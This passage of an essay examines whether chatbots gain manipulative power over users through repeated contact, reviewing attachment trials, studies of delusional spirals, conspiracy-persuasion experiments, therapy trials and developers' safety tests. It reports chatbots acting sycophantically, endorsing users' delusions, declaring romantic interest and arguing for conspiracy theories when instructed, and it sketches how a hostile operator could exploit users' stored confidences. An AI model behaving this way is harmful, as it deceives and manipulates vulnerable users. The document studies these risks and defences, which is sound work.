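Scam gangs may also use chatbots more if human labour becomes harder to use. In August 2026 Cambodia's government said that the country no longer hosted any scam compounds, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). Gressel and colleagues expect such crackdowns to push gangs towards automation, because chatbots, unlike workers, don't need housing that police can raid. It is equally possible that the gangs will move their workers to another country.

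The objection also applies mainly to scams in which a chatbot does a human fraudster's job. No gang could employ enough people to sit in on millions of private conversations, wait until someone mentions an inheritance and then recommend a particular fund. An operator, an insider or a new owner could make a chatbot do this, so the comparison with what criminals managed before AI offers little reassurance here.

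## Repeated contact: does influence build up over time?

The fourth premise is that a chatbot's influence on a person grows with repeated contact, so that a request after a year of conversation is more likely to succeed than the same request on the first evening. Repetition alone can also raise the chance of eventual success, without any growth in influence. If a hostile chatbot has a 1% chance of success each time it asks for something, and the attempts are independent, it will have succeeded with about 40% of people after 50 attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395), even though the last attempt is no more likely to work than the first. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a man who has turned down a fund ten times will probably turn it down again and may wonder why the chatbot keeps bringing it up.

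At least four things could build up during that year. One is the widower's trust that the chatbot is competent and means well. If it has given him sound advice about his boiler and his tax form, he may not check what it tells him about a fund. He may also become attached to the chatbot and miss it if it disappeared. The operator could then put pressure on him by withholding it, and refusing a request could feel like letting down a friend. Meanwhile, the operator collects information, such as when his life insurance pays out and which subjects make him defensive, and can use it to decide what to ask for and when. Finally, he may become isolated from people who would correct him. If he spends his evenings with the chatbot and no longer phones his son, nobody else will hear about the fund before he buys it.

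These four don't have to grow together. People can trust a calculator without being attached to it, for example, or stay attached to relatives they know to be unreliable. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism on university students' use* suggests that attachment to chatbots may come before trust, the reverse of the order in traditional theories. Users may form a bond through conversation before they have thought about reliability, and the bond may then make them more willing to follow recommendations. If so, a hostile chatbot could influence users without first building a long record of being right.

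### Four long studies

The main evidence comes from four studies of people who used ordinary chatbots for weeks or months. Three are randomised trials: Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*; Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI; and Guingrich and Graziano (2025), *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. The fourth, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Living with AI Companions*, is a survey of users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities.

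| Study | People | Duration | What the researchers assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes every weekday | How friendly the chatbot was, whether the topics were emotional or political, and whether it could use earlier chats |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks, at least 5 minutes a day | Text or one of two styles of voice, and personal, impersonal or free topics |
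| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | The companion chatbot Replika or word games |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 users, out of 1,182 at the start | About 12 months | Nothing |

The survey can show correlations, but not causes. The same is true of some trial results. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to talk to a voice, but participants chose how long to talk, so any link between long conversations and loneliness would not show that one caused the other.

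### Attachment

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of an open-weight Llama model that differed in friendliness. They added a steering vector, which is a set of numbers, to the model's internal calculations to make it friendlier, or subtracted it to make the model colder. The friendlier versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. In the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points.

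Attachment moved the other way. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with friendlier versions. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to one described in addiction research, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less.

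That 23% overstates the effect of friendliness because it includes people who talked to the cold versions. Friendlier versions produced one extra case for every 23 people. Friendlier versions that also discussed emotional subjects produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with a cold chatbot that discussed politics. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may have been a reaction to that rather than steady growth. Still, one extra case for every 11 people would mean about 90,000 cases on a service with a million users.

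Attachment peaked at a friendliness setting of 0.5, halfway between the unmodified model and the friendliest version. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.3, and models had been getting friendlier each year. A hostile operator would therefore not need to build an unusually friendly chatbot, since many ordinary ones are already close to the setting that produces the most attachment.

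At the end of the month, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, so the difference at most suggests that repeated contact had an effect.

In Fang and colleagues' trial, emotional dependence was low after the first week, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were more dependent at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier dependence. Longer conversations may create dependence, or people who are becoming dependent may talk for longer. Average daily use hardly changed from just over five minutes, which is some evidence against a self-reinforcing habit, although participants were required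 to talk for at least five minutes a day.

The trial's randomised comparisons are hard to interpret. In the paper, people who spoke to the chatbot were slightly less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users. In another version of the abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. How someone talks to a chatbot may therefore matter less than who they are and how much they use it.

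Attachment matters for manipulation partly because the operator can change the chatbot or take it away. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. These were ordinary product updates that weren't meant to cause distress, but a hostile operator could threaten similar changes to pressure users.

### Trust

None of these studies directly measured whether people became less critical of what the chatbot told them. The closest measure is Kirk and colleagues' "reliance", which covers wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice and using its information. People who talked about emotional subjects relied on the chatbot more than people who talked about politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The comparison was randomised, so this is fairly good evidence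 that confiding in a chatbot makes people rely on it more over time.

Other signs of trust did not grow. Participants found the friendly and cold versions about equally helpful, and the difference between them did not change significantly during the month. Friendlier versions made people see the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, but this shift leveled off after a week. Participants in the seven-day scam study also came to trust a chatbot within days, and if most trust forms this quickly, a fraudster gains little by waiting a year.

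It is also unclear whether friendship makes people believe a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people answered general-knowledge questions with a chatbot's help. How much they changed their answers depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on whether they thought it was conscious. A person may accept a fact from a chatbot because it seems intelligent but lend it money because it seems to be a friend, so the kind of trust a fraudster needs depends on the fraud.

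### Information about the user

The operator can collect more information about a user even if the user's feelings do not grow, because a bored user still reveals things. Kirk and colleagues' participants were quite comfortable sharing personal information with every version of the chatbot, scoring 68 out of 100 on average. Emotional conversations made them more comfortable than political ones did, and the gap grew from 4 points to 9 in four weeks. On Character.AI, people who used their chatbots most intensively at the start also disclosed more roughly a year later.

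Stored conversations also change the chatbot's replies. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue in *The User-In-Context Framework* that a user at interaction 500 is talking to a meaningfully different chatbot from the one at interaction 10, because the earlier exchanges have shaped it. The paper is theoretical, and the best test so far gives the claim limited support. Kirk and colleagues let some chatbots use records of earlier sessions. Participants noticed, rating these chatbots' memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the others. But memory did not make the chatbots more engaging or likeable, and it had mostly no effect on the other outcomes.

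This is a good reason to doubt that memory alone makes people fond of a chatbot. But a hostile operator could also use the same records to choose which users to approach, and when. The experiments on personalised messages, in which a short profile added little, did not test this use of the records either, because they measured how well a message worked on people the researchers had already chosen.

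### Other people's correction

A friend or relative can stop a fraud by asking a sceptical question, so it matters whether chatbots reduce contact with other people. In Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, people who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both of these average changes.

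Guingrich and Graziano did have a comparison group, which played word games instead. Three weeks with Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships, but with 183 participants the trial could easily have missed a small effect. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships. The measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike, and the researchers did not experimentally vary how much people wanted company, so these findings show only who is likely to be affected.

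The year-long survey is closer to the widower's situation. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users of Character.AI spent less time with other people in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links were small. Through continued use, a one standard deviation difference in early use went with a difference of only about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations in later well-being. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with other people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Each may lead to the other. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, a page on an app maker's website, describes another 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later use.

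Of the 439 people who answered the second Character.AI survey, 108 had stopped using the service. Among the 331 who stayed, the number who described their chatbot as some kind of companion rose from 173 to 217. A hostile operator could benefit from such departures even if chatbots don't isolate anyone. If sociable users leave and lonely ones stay, a larger share of the users left after a year will have no one to ask about an investment.

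### How a chatbot and a user can amplify each other's beliefs

Trust, attachment and isolation may reinforce one another in rare cases where a user loses touch with reality. Dohnány and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, call this a technological *folie à deux*, after a condition in which two people share and strengthen the same delusion. In their account, a user mentions a suspicion, perhaps that her coworkers are plotting against her, and a sycophantic chatbot treats it as reasonable. She takes the reply as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and comes back more certain. The chatbot bases its next answer partly on her more certain message, so that answer is likely to be even more supportive. If she also withdraws from her friends, she loses the people who might have disagreed.

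To test this, the researchers simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other, which shows that the loop can occur between two programs. But no people took part, and the researchers had told the chatbot which attitude to take, from encouraging paranoia to questioning it. Two of the researchers have seen similar cases among patients with psychosis or mania in British clinics, but without a comparison group they can't tell how much the chatbots contributed.

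*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. About half developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and one died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 78% of a sample.

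More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (more than 80%, according to the paper's introduction), and 37.5% attributed great importance to the user or their ideas. Some dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs or claimed to understand the user as nobody else did. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. The romantic messages may have prolonged the conversations, or people may have become romantic in conversations that would have been long anyway.

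The harm in these cases was unintended, and the researchers selected the transcripts because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how common such spirals are. The transcripts show that some people will follow a chatbot very far into a belief, but not that anyone could have chosen which belief. In the psychiatrists' account, the chatbot strengthens a belief the user already holds, whereas a fraudster has to plant a particular one, such as that a non-existent fund is safe. A fraudster could, however, look for users whose existing fears suit the fraud, such as people who already distrust their bank.

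### How often ordinary conversations go wrong

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published the best figures on how often this happens. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, leave them with value judgments that were not their own, or lead them to act against their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. Some users appeared to have adopted conspiracy theories that the chatbot had endorsed, and to have acted on them, but none of this influence was intended.

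These are shares of conversations, not of people. If the risk were the same in every conversation, someone who had 1,000 conversations a year would have a 53% chance of at least one severe case. But the cases probably cluster among a small number of users, so the share of people affected should be far lower. Sharma and colleagues couldn't check this because they looked at each conversation separately to protect privacy. They argue plausibly that repeated episodes compound, since someone who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in situations shaped by those beliefs, but their data cannot confirm it.

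They also found that, among conversations users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This doesn't show that chatbots became more harmful, because the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave the moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is harming them. A harmful relationship with a chatbot could therefore continue for a long time without a complaint.

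### Whether people really become attached

Psychologists disagree about whether these bonds count as "attachment". *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that covered 12 studies. According to the review, people form meaningful connections with chatbots and robots, but the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

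Others think the bonds are strong. In a study described in a Harvard article, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, although users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Karen Shen (2026), a researcher at the University of British Columbia, argues that chatbot addiction is real and that ignoring it would leave problems undiagnosed. She acknowledges the critics' main objection, that there is too little evidence of people suffering serious consequences or becoming unable to function.

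The weakness of the research favours the sceptics. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Almost all were surveys, most of them conducted at a single point in time, and 20 of the 37 sampled university students. The studies used "dependence", "addiction" and "reliance" inconsistently. A loose definition can also make dependence look widespread. One survey in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* classified 76% of 1,000 users as lightly to moderately dependent.

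In a 2021 study by the communication researchers Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis, people talked repeatedly over three weeks to Mitsuku, a popular chatbot at the time, and their sense of a relationship with it weakened. Mitsuku mostly followed prewritten rules and was much worse at conversation than a language model. But the decline in enjoyment in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that the novelty still wears off with better technology.

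A fraudster can exploit someone whose bond with a chatbot falls well short of clinical addiction. The widower might do what the chatbot asks just to avoid an awkward argument, much as people buy raffle tickets from neighbours they hardly know. The sceptics' review is therefore a good reason to reject claims of mass addiction to chatbots, but it is weaker evidence on whether familiarity makes a request harder to refuse.

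### Long studies without a hostile aim, and short ones with it

Most of the long studies did not test chatbots with a hostile aim, and most of those that did were short. Apart from the seven-day scam study, the persuasion experiments usually lasted for a single conversation. Nobody has shown in a controlled study that a chatbot can manipulate someone more easily after months of contact than on the first day.

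It is reasonable to draw some conclusions about fraud from studies of ordinary use, because a patient fraudster can let a chatbot behave normally until it makes its request. For the widower, the first eleven months of such a fraud would be the same as ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues' trial is therefore a fair guide to the early part of that period, although its participants were paid and talked for only a few minutes a day. On that evidence, he would probably come to enjoy the chatbot less, rely on it somewhat more for personal matters and tell it more about himself.

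The results apply less well to a chatbot that pressures its users throughout. In the study of companion apps' farewells, people who felt manipulated were more inclined to leave, so constant pressure could destroy trust as fast as friendly conversation builds it. A hostile operator has to choose between making requests often and waiting to make them. Waiting means paying for months of conversation with people who may quit before the request comes.

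Researchers could test the premise without harming anyone. They could randomly assign people to talk to a friendly chatbot either for a month or just once, and then have it make the same request of both groups with a covert goal, such as steering a small bonus towards one of two equally good charities. If the people who had talked to it for a month complied more often, that would be evidence that repeated contact has an effect, and would give a value for *a* in the earlier formula.

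Until then, the value of *a* is a matter of judgment. The evidence fits a multiplier that rises within days or weeks and then levels off for most people. That is a weaker effect than Rosenberg describes, in which a system becomes more influential with every exchange. The multiplier could be much larger for a small minority who confide heavily in chatbots and have few other people to talk to. An average across all users would obscure the effect on these people, but a fraudster with access to their conversations could easily identify them.

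## Benefits of the same abilities and how to weigh them

A fraudster who wants to exploit a widower needs a chatbot that is patient, sounds sympathetic, remembers what he has said and tailors its arguments to him. A good tutor or counsellor needs much the same abilities, so restricting them would also make chatbots less useful for teaching and counselling. The evidence of benefit is good for correcting false beliefs, mixed for therapy and limited for most other uses.

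### Correcting false beliefs

The best-known experiments are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their reasons and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for about eight minutes, while a control group talked to it about something neutral. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. Follow-ups to the first experiment after ten days and two months found no significant rebound. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's effect had mostly faded after five to ten months, which is longer than Costello and colleagues waited.

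These figures come from the original paper, which *Science* has since flagged. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the published analysis did not screen participants as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

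Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then tried to find out why it works by removing one element at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 participants. In the first, the normal chatbot lowered belief by 10.9 points, but one told to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. Warning people that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no clear difference (belief fell by 9.1 points), though the experiment could have missed a moderate one. In the second, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, compared with 1.4 in the control group. A single tailored message had roughly four fifths of the conversation's effect.

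This benefit therefore seems to depend mainly on tailored argument. The chatbot doesn't need a long memory or months of friendship with the user, and it can be open about its aim. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that it also works when people think the AI is human, so it doesn't depend on trust in machines. The tailoring doesn't have to appeal to someone's values either. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot discuss the 2020 election with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud. Arguments tailored to their values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information, and the firmest believers changed their minds most.

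The method also works when few facts are available, though less strongly. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points relative to an unrelated conversation and by about 6 relative to a fact sheet. Evidence was mixed on whether the conversations made people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories.

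### The same method in reverse

Chatbots can also talk people into conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points or lowered it by 12.1. The ordinary version had similar effects (11.9 and 12.9), so its safeguards offered no protection here. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than those against it.

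Two further results are more encouraging. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against the conspiracy, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing in favour, partly by selecting true facts that gave a false impression. In the last experiment, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy even when told to argue for it, whereas Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did as instructed. Developers' choices therefore partly determine whether a chatbot's ability to argue favours the truth.

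### Therapy, company and teaching

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau et al., 2025) reports the main trial of a therapy chatbot, Therabot, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users. Anxiety fell by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%.

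Those percentages compare people with their own earlier state, so they overstate what the chatbot achieved. People tend to join a trial when they feel especially bad, and some would have improved anyway. Cheng (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that the comparison group was on a waiting list. Therabot's users improved more than that group, which shows that the chatbot was better than waiting, but not that it is as good as a therapist or that its conversation helped more than another kind of regular attention would have.

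Later results are weaker. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review that found modest reductions in depressive symptoms but poor-quality trials. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports no improvement among women around the time of childbirth. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes what is probably the same study, in which mothers had access to the chatbot for a full year. Offering a chatbot to new mothers in general is a harder test than giving one to people with a diagnosis, because many of the mothers may have had few symptoms to reduce.

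Apparent empathy may not be enough for treatment. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which chatbots seemed remarkably empathetic but did not consistently adapt their techniques to the person. The harms are no better measured. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health risks of chatbots. The review listed 22 types of harm but could not establish how often problems such as sycophancy occur or how they affect users.

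The trials discussed earlier found little or no average benefit for loneliness. However, Dohnány and colleagues note that some people report that a chatbot made them happier or reduced their suicidal thoughts. The average could be near zero even if a companion helps some people a great deal and makes others worse.

Patience and explanations fitted to the student ought to help in teaching, but the evidence for large gains is weaker than it looked. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that Springer Nature retracted a prominent analysis of 51 earlier studies in April 2026 because of discrepancies in it. The analysis had found large gains in students' performance. Its retraction doesn't show that chatbots are bad tutors.

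### The people most helped and most exposed

The people who could gain most from a patient chatbot may also be the easiest to exploit with one. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that people with serious symptoms said they could trust the chatbot, Therabot, about as much as a mental health professional. That trust probably makes treatment easier, but it would also help a criminal who took over a similar service to manipulate its users.

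The experiments on conspiracy theories provide some direct evidence of this overlap. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were more resistant. Belief differed by 17.5 points depending on which side the chatbot argued among the quarter of participants who were hardest to influence, and by 39.1 points among the easiest quarter. The researchers did not report results for lonely people, so this shows only that people who are more open to good arguments can also be more open to bad ones.

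Illness can have a similar effect. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, which makes a chatbot's false reassurance more dangerous for them. Socially anxious people may find a chatbot easier to talk to because it can't reject them, but using it to replace difficult conversations with other people may delay their recovery.

Restricting chatbots' memory or warmth would affect some people more than others. A woman with a therapist and close friends would lose little. Someone on a long waiting list for therapy may lose the only help available at two in the morning, but may also have nobody to notice if the chatbot starts recommending loans.

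### Three ways to weigh a limit on memory

A government could require companion chatbots to delete whatever a user said more than 30 days ago. The widower's chatbot would then keep what he said about this week's quarrel with his son, but not what he said about his pension in the spring. An operator who was hostile from the start could ignore the rule, so it would mainly help by limiting what criminals find when they take over a legitimate service.

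The first way to weigh this proposal is to add up its expected gains and losses. In an invented example, a service has a million users who value the longer memory at an average of $2 a year each, so the rule costs them $2 million a year. Each year there is a 3% chance that criminals gain control of the service and take $20,000 from each of 10,000 users. The rule would protect half of those users from the theft.

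expected saving = 0.03 × 5,000 × $20,000 = $3 million

The rule is then worth adopting. But if the chance of a takeover is only 1%, the saving falls to $1 million, which is less than the rule costs. The break-even point is 2%, and nobody has the data to tell 1% from 3%. The $2 figure is also uncertain. Memory did not make the chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial more likeable, which suggests that most users would lose little under the rule.

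A second approach counts only marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing tools allow. Criminals who break into the widower's email could also learn about his pension and his son. If 60% of the people the rule protects would have lost the money to another fraud anyway, only 40% of the $3 million saving counts. That leaves $1.2 million, which is less than the rule costs.

A careful version of the first calculation would also leave those people out, so the second approach partly corrects the first. But it is hard to choose what the second approach should compare with. Emails do not show how a man responds to pressure every evening, so 60% may be far too high. If "existing tools" include rival companion apps with unlimited memory, each app adds almost no risk, because criminals could take over another one instead. Every company could then argue that its own records were harmless,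 no matter how dangerous all the companies' records were together.

Benefits, too, should be measured against what people would otherwise use. A debunking chatbot should be compared with a good fact sheet, which slightly reduces its advantage in the experiments run after the Trump and Kirk shootings. A therapy chatbot should be compared with a waiting list only for people who can't get a therapist.

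A third approach rules out trading one person's manipulation for another's convenience. On this view, no number of users gaining $2 worth of convenience can justify exposing one of them to manipulation. This approach includes process harm, which the dollar figures leave out. If criminals manipulated the widower for months but he kept his money, neither calculation would include him.

| Approach | Verdict if the chance of a takeover is 3% | Verdict if it is 1% |
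|---|---|---|
| Expected gains and losses | Adopt: saves $3 million, costs $2 million | Reject: saves $1 million, costs $2 million |
| Marginal risk | Reject: saves $1.2 million, costs $2 million | Reject: saves $0.4 million, costs $2 million |
| No trading of manipulation for convenience | Adopt | Adopt |

The third approach is more plausible if it distinguishes between manipulating someone and running a service that a criminal might misuse. Without that distinction, a strict version would also forbid the telephone, since fraudsters use it and most calls are merely convenient. With it, the approach would forbid an operator from ever using people's stored confidences against them, but might let informed users choose a longer chatbot memory and accept the risk themselves.

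Users would also lose some things that matter more than convenience. Suppose a woman's companion chatbot remembers the early signs of her previous episodes of mania and reminds her to call her doctor. If the rule deletes those records, it protects the widower but takes away her reminders. A principle against trading manipulation for convenience doesn't settle whose interests should come first, so they have to be weighed. The third approach is therefore most useful for deciding what an operator may do with people's confidences, and the first, with the second as a correction, is most useful for deciding how long it may keep them.

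### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

The balance also depends on whether AI helps people who fight manipulation as much as those who practise it. The 43 experts in Kelley and colleagues' workshops expected both sides to benefit, but thought attackers would be ahead at first and defences would strengthen later. They hoped to use AI to detect harmful content, conduct investigations, counter propaganda and support victims. AI could also spare human moderators some of the most distressing material.

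Some of the experimental evidence supports this optimism. Honest persuaders seem to lose little by being honest, because debunking chatbots were barely less effective when they kept to accurate claims and were open about their aim. Deceivers lose more when they hide their aim or have to be accurate. In the bookshop experiment discussed earlier, a chatbot that hid its sales effort sold fewer sponsored books, and limiting GPT-4o to accurate claims removed most of its ability to promote conspiracies.

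Defenders may have a further advantage once people talk to each other. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked some participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after talking to the chatbot, and to say how likely they were to share it. The share who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the chatbot argued against it, and rose by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, after the chatbot argued for it. No one published these posts, but the result suggests that people are more careful about spreading a doubtful claim than about believing it.

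That advantage matters less in a private conversation, where a fraudster doesn't need his victim to post anything. Corrections are also less useful there. In the first of these experiments, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But the researchers knew who had heard the false claims and rebutted them straight away. Nobody would know to correct the widower until his money was gone, and he might not believe a stranger over his companion. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information is badly wrong.

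Defenders also have to search through many harmless conversations. Suppose one in 1,000 is a scam, and a detection tool catches 90% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a million conversations it finds 900 scams and raises 9,990 false alarms, so about 11 of every 12 conversations it flags are harmless. A company that blocked everyone the tool flagged would soon lose customers. The fraudster can make far more mistakes, because he loses almost nothing when an approach fails. Many older defences also rely on recognising known images or texts, but a chatbot can write something new for every target.

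Whether attackers or defenders gain more therefore depends on the kind of manipulation. Defenders can see a public falsehood and answer it openly, and they benefit from people's reluctance to spread things that may be untrue. Attackers have the advantage for now in slow frauds carried out in private chats, because a defender may not find out about the conversation until it is over.

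## Safeguards in the product and how well they work

If defenders rarely see a private fraud until it is over, it may be better to change the chatbot before anyone misuses it. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why this is difficult, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

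Chatbots are partway through this process. A company that doesn't yet sell advertising in its chats can still rule it out without losing revenue, but in five years advertising may pay for the whole service. Users' habits settle too. Some people already grieve when a routine update changes their companion's personality, so a safeguard that made companions less affectionate would probably upset more people in 2030 than now.

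Early rules may also restrict the wrong things. A regulator who acted on Rosenberg's warning in 2023 might have banned webcams that read users' faces and restricted personal profiles. Later experiments found that giving a chatbot a short profile of the user barely makes it more persuasive, while having it make many factual claims does, so the rule would have cost companies money and protected few people.

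Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. For chatbots, that favours cheap measures that also produce information, such as tests and incident records, over measures that force companies to rebuild their products. Waiting for proof is harder to justify when victims can't recover what they lose.

### Testing before release

A developer can test how far a chatbot changes people's minds, or how often it uses manipulative tactics. Google DeepMind (2026) calls these efficacy and propensity and recommends measuring both, since Akbulut and colleagues found that one did not reliably predict the other. Studies like theirs need thousands of people, too many to recruit for every new version of a model. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first public release, but repeats this for a later version only if the model's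 abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier judgment. A more persuasive update could be released without a full assessment, because persuasiveness can change without a change in model size, as it probably did between two versions of GPT-4o.

Tests that reuse old conversations are cheaper. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses 589 excerpts from the chat logs of delusional spirals described earlier, involving 18 people. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. The researchers showed each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and then moved on to the user's next real message. Another model, GPT-5.1, checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user. The scoring method came from the earlier study of those logs and makes some mistakes.

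The models differed greatly. Delusion-related behaviour appeared in 86% of the original replies, compared with about 70% of replies from a version of Grok 4.20, 64% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% from GPT-5.4. Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo (50% against 32%). Judging a model by a single score could also be misleading. One small Qwen model showed delusion-related behaviour in only about 13% of replies, but when users talked about hurting themselves or others, it discouraged them just 5% of the time, against 63% for GPT-5.4.

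Some model behaviour got worse in longer conversations, which a company would miss if it tested only short chats. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, how often the model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% if it had also seen 350 earlier messages.

The 86% is not a fair baseline for progress, because the researchers picked excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o itself scored only 50% when they ran it again. That gap may also mean that the test underestimates bad behavior in real products, because it left out their system prompts and memories. The excerpts come from only 18 people, so they may not represent other users.

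DelusionEval measures unintended harm, so a good score doesn't show that a model would resist a hostile operator. A test run before release can't cover instructions an operator writes afterwards, or an open-weight model a criminal has retrained. Such a test could expose a company that exploits its own users, but only if outsiders run it on the finished product.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

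Several developers publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the steps the company will take once a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In the current version, from April 2026, a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this results in additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google would then have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. Possible safeguards include monitoring, closing accounts and verifying users' identities.

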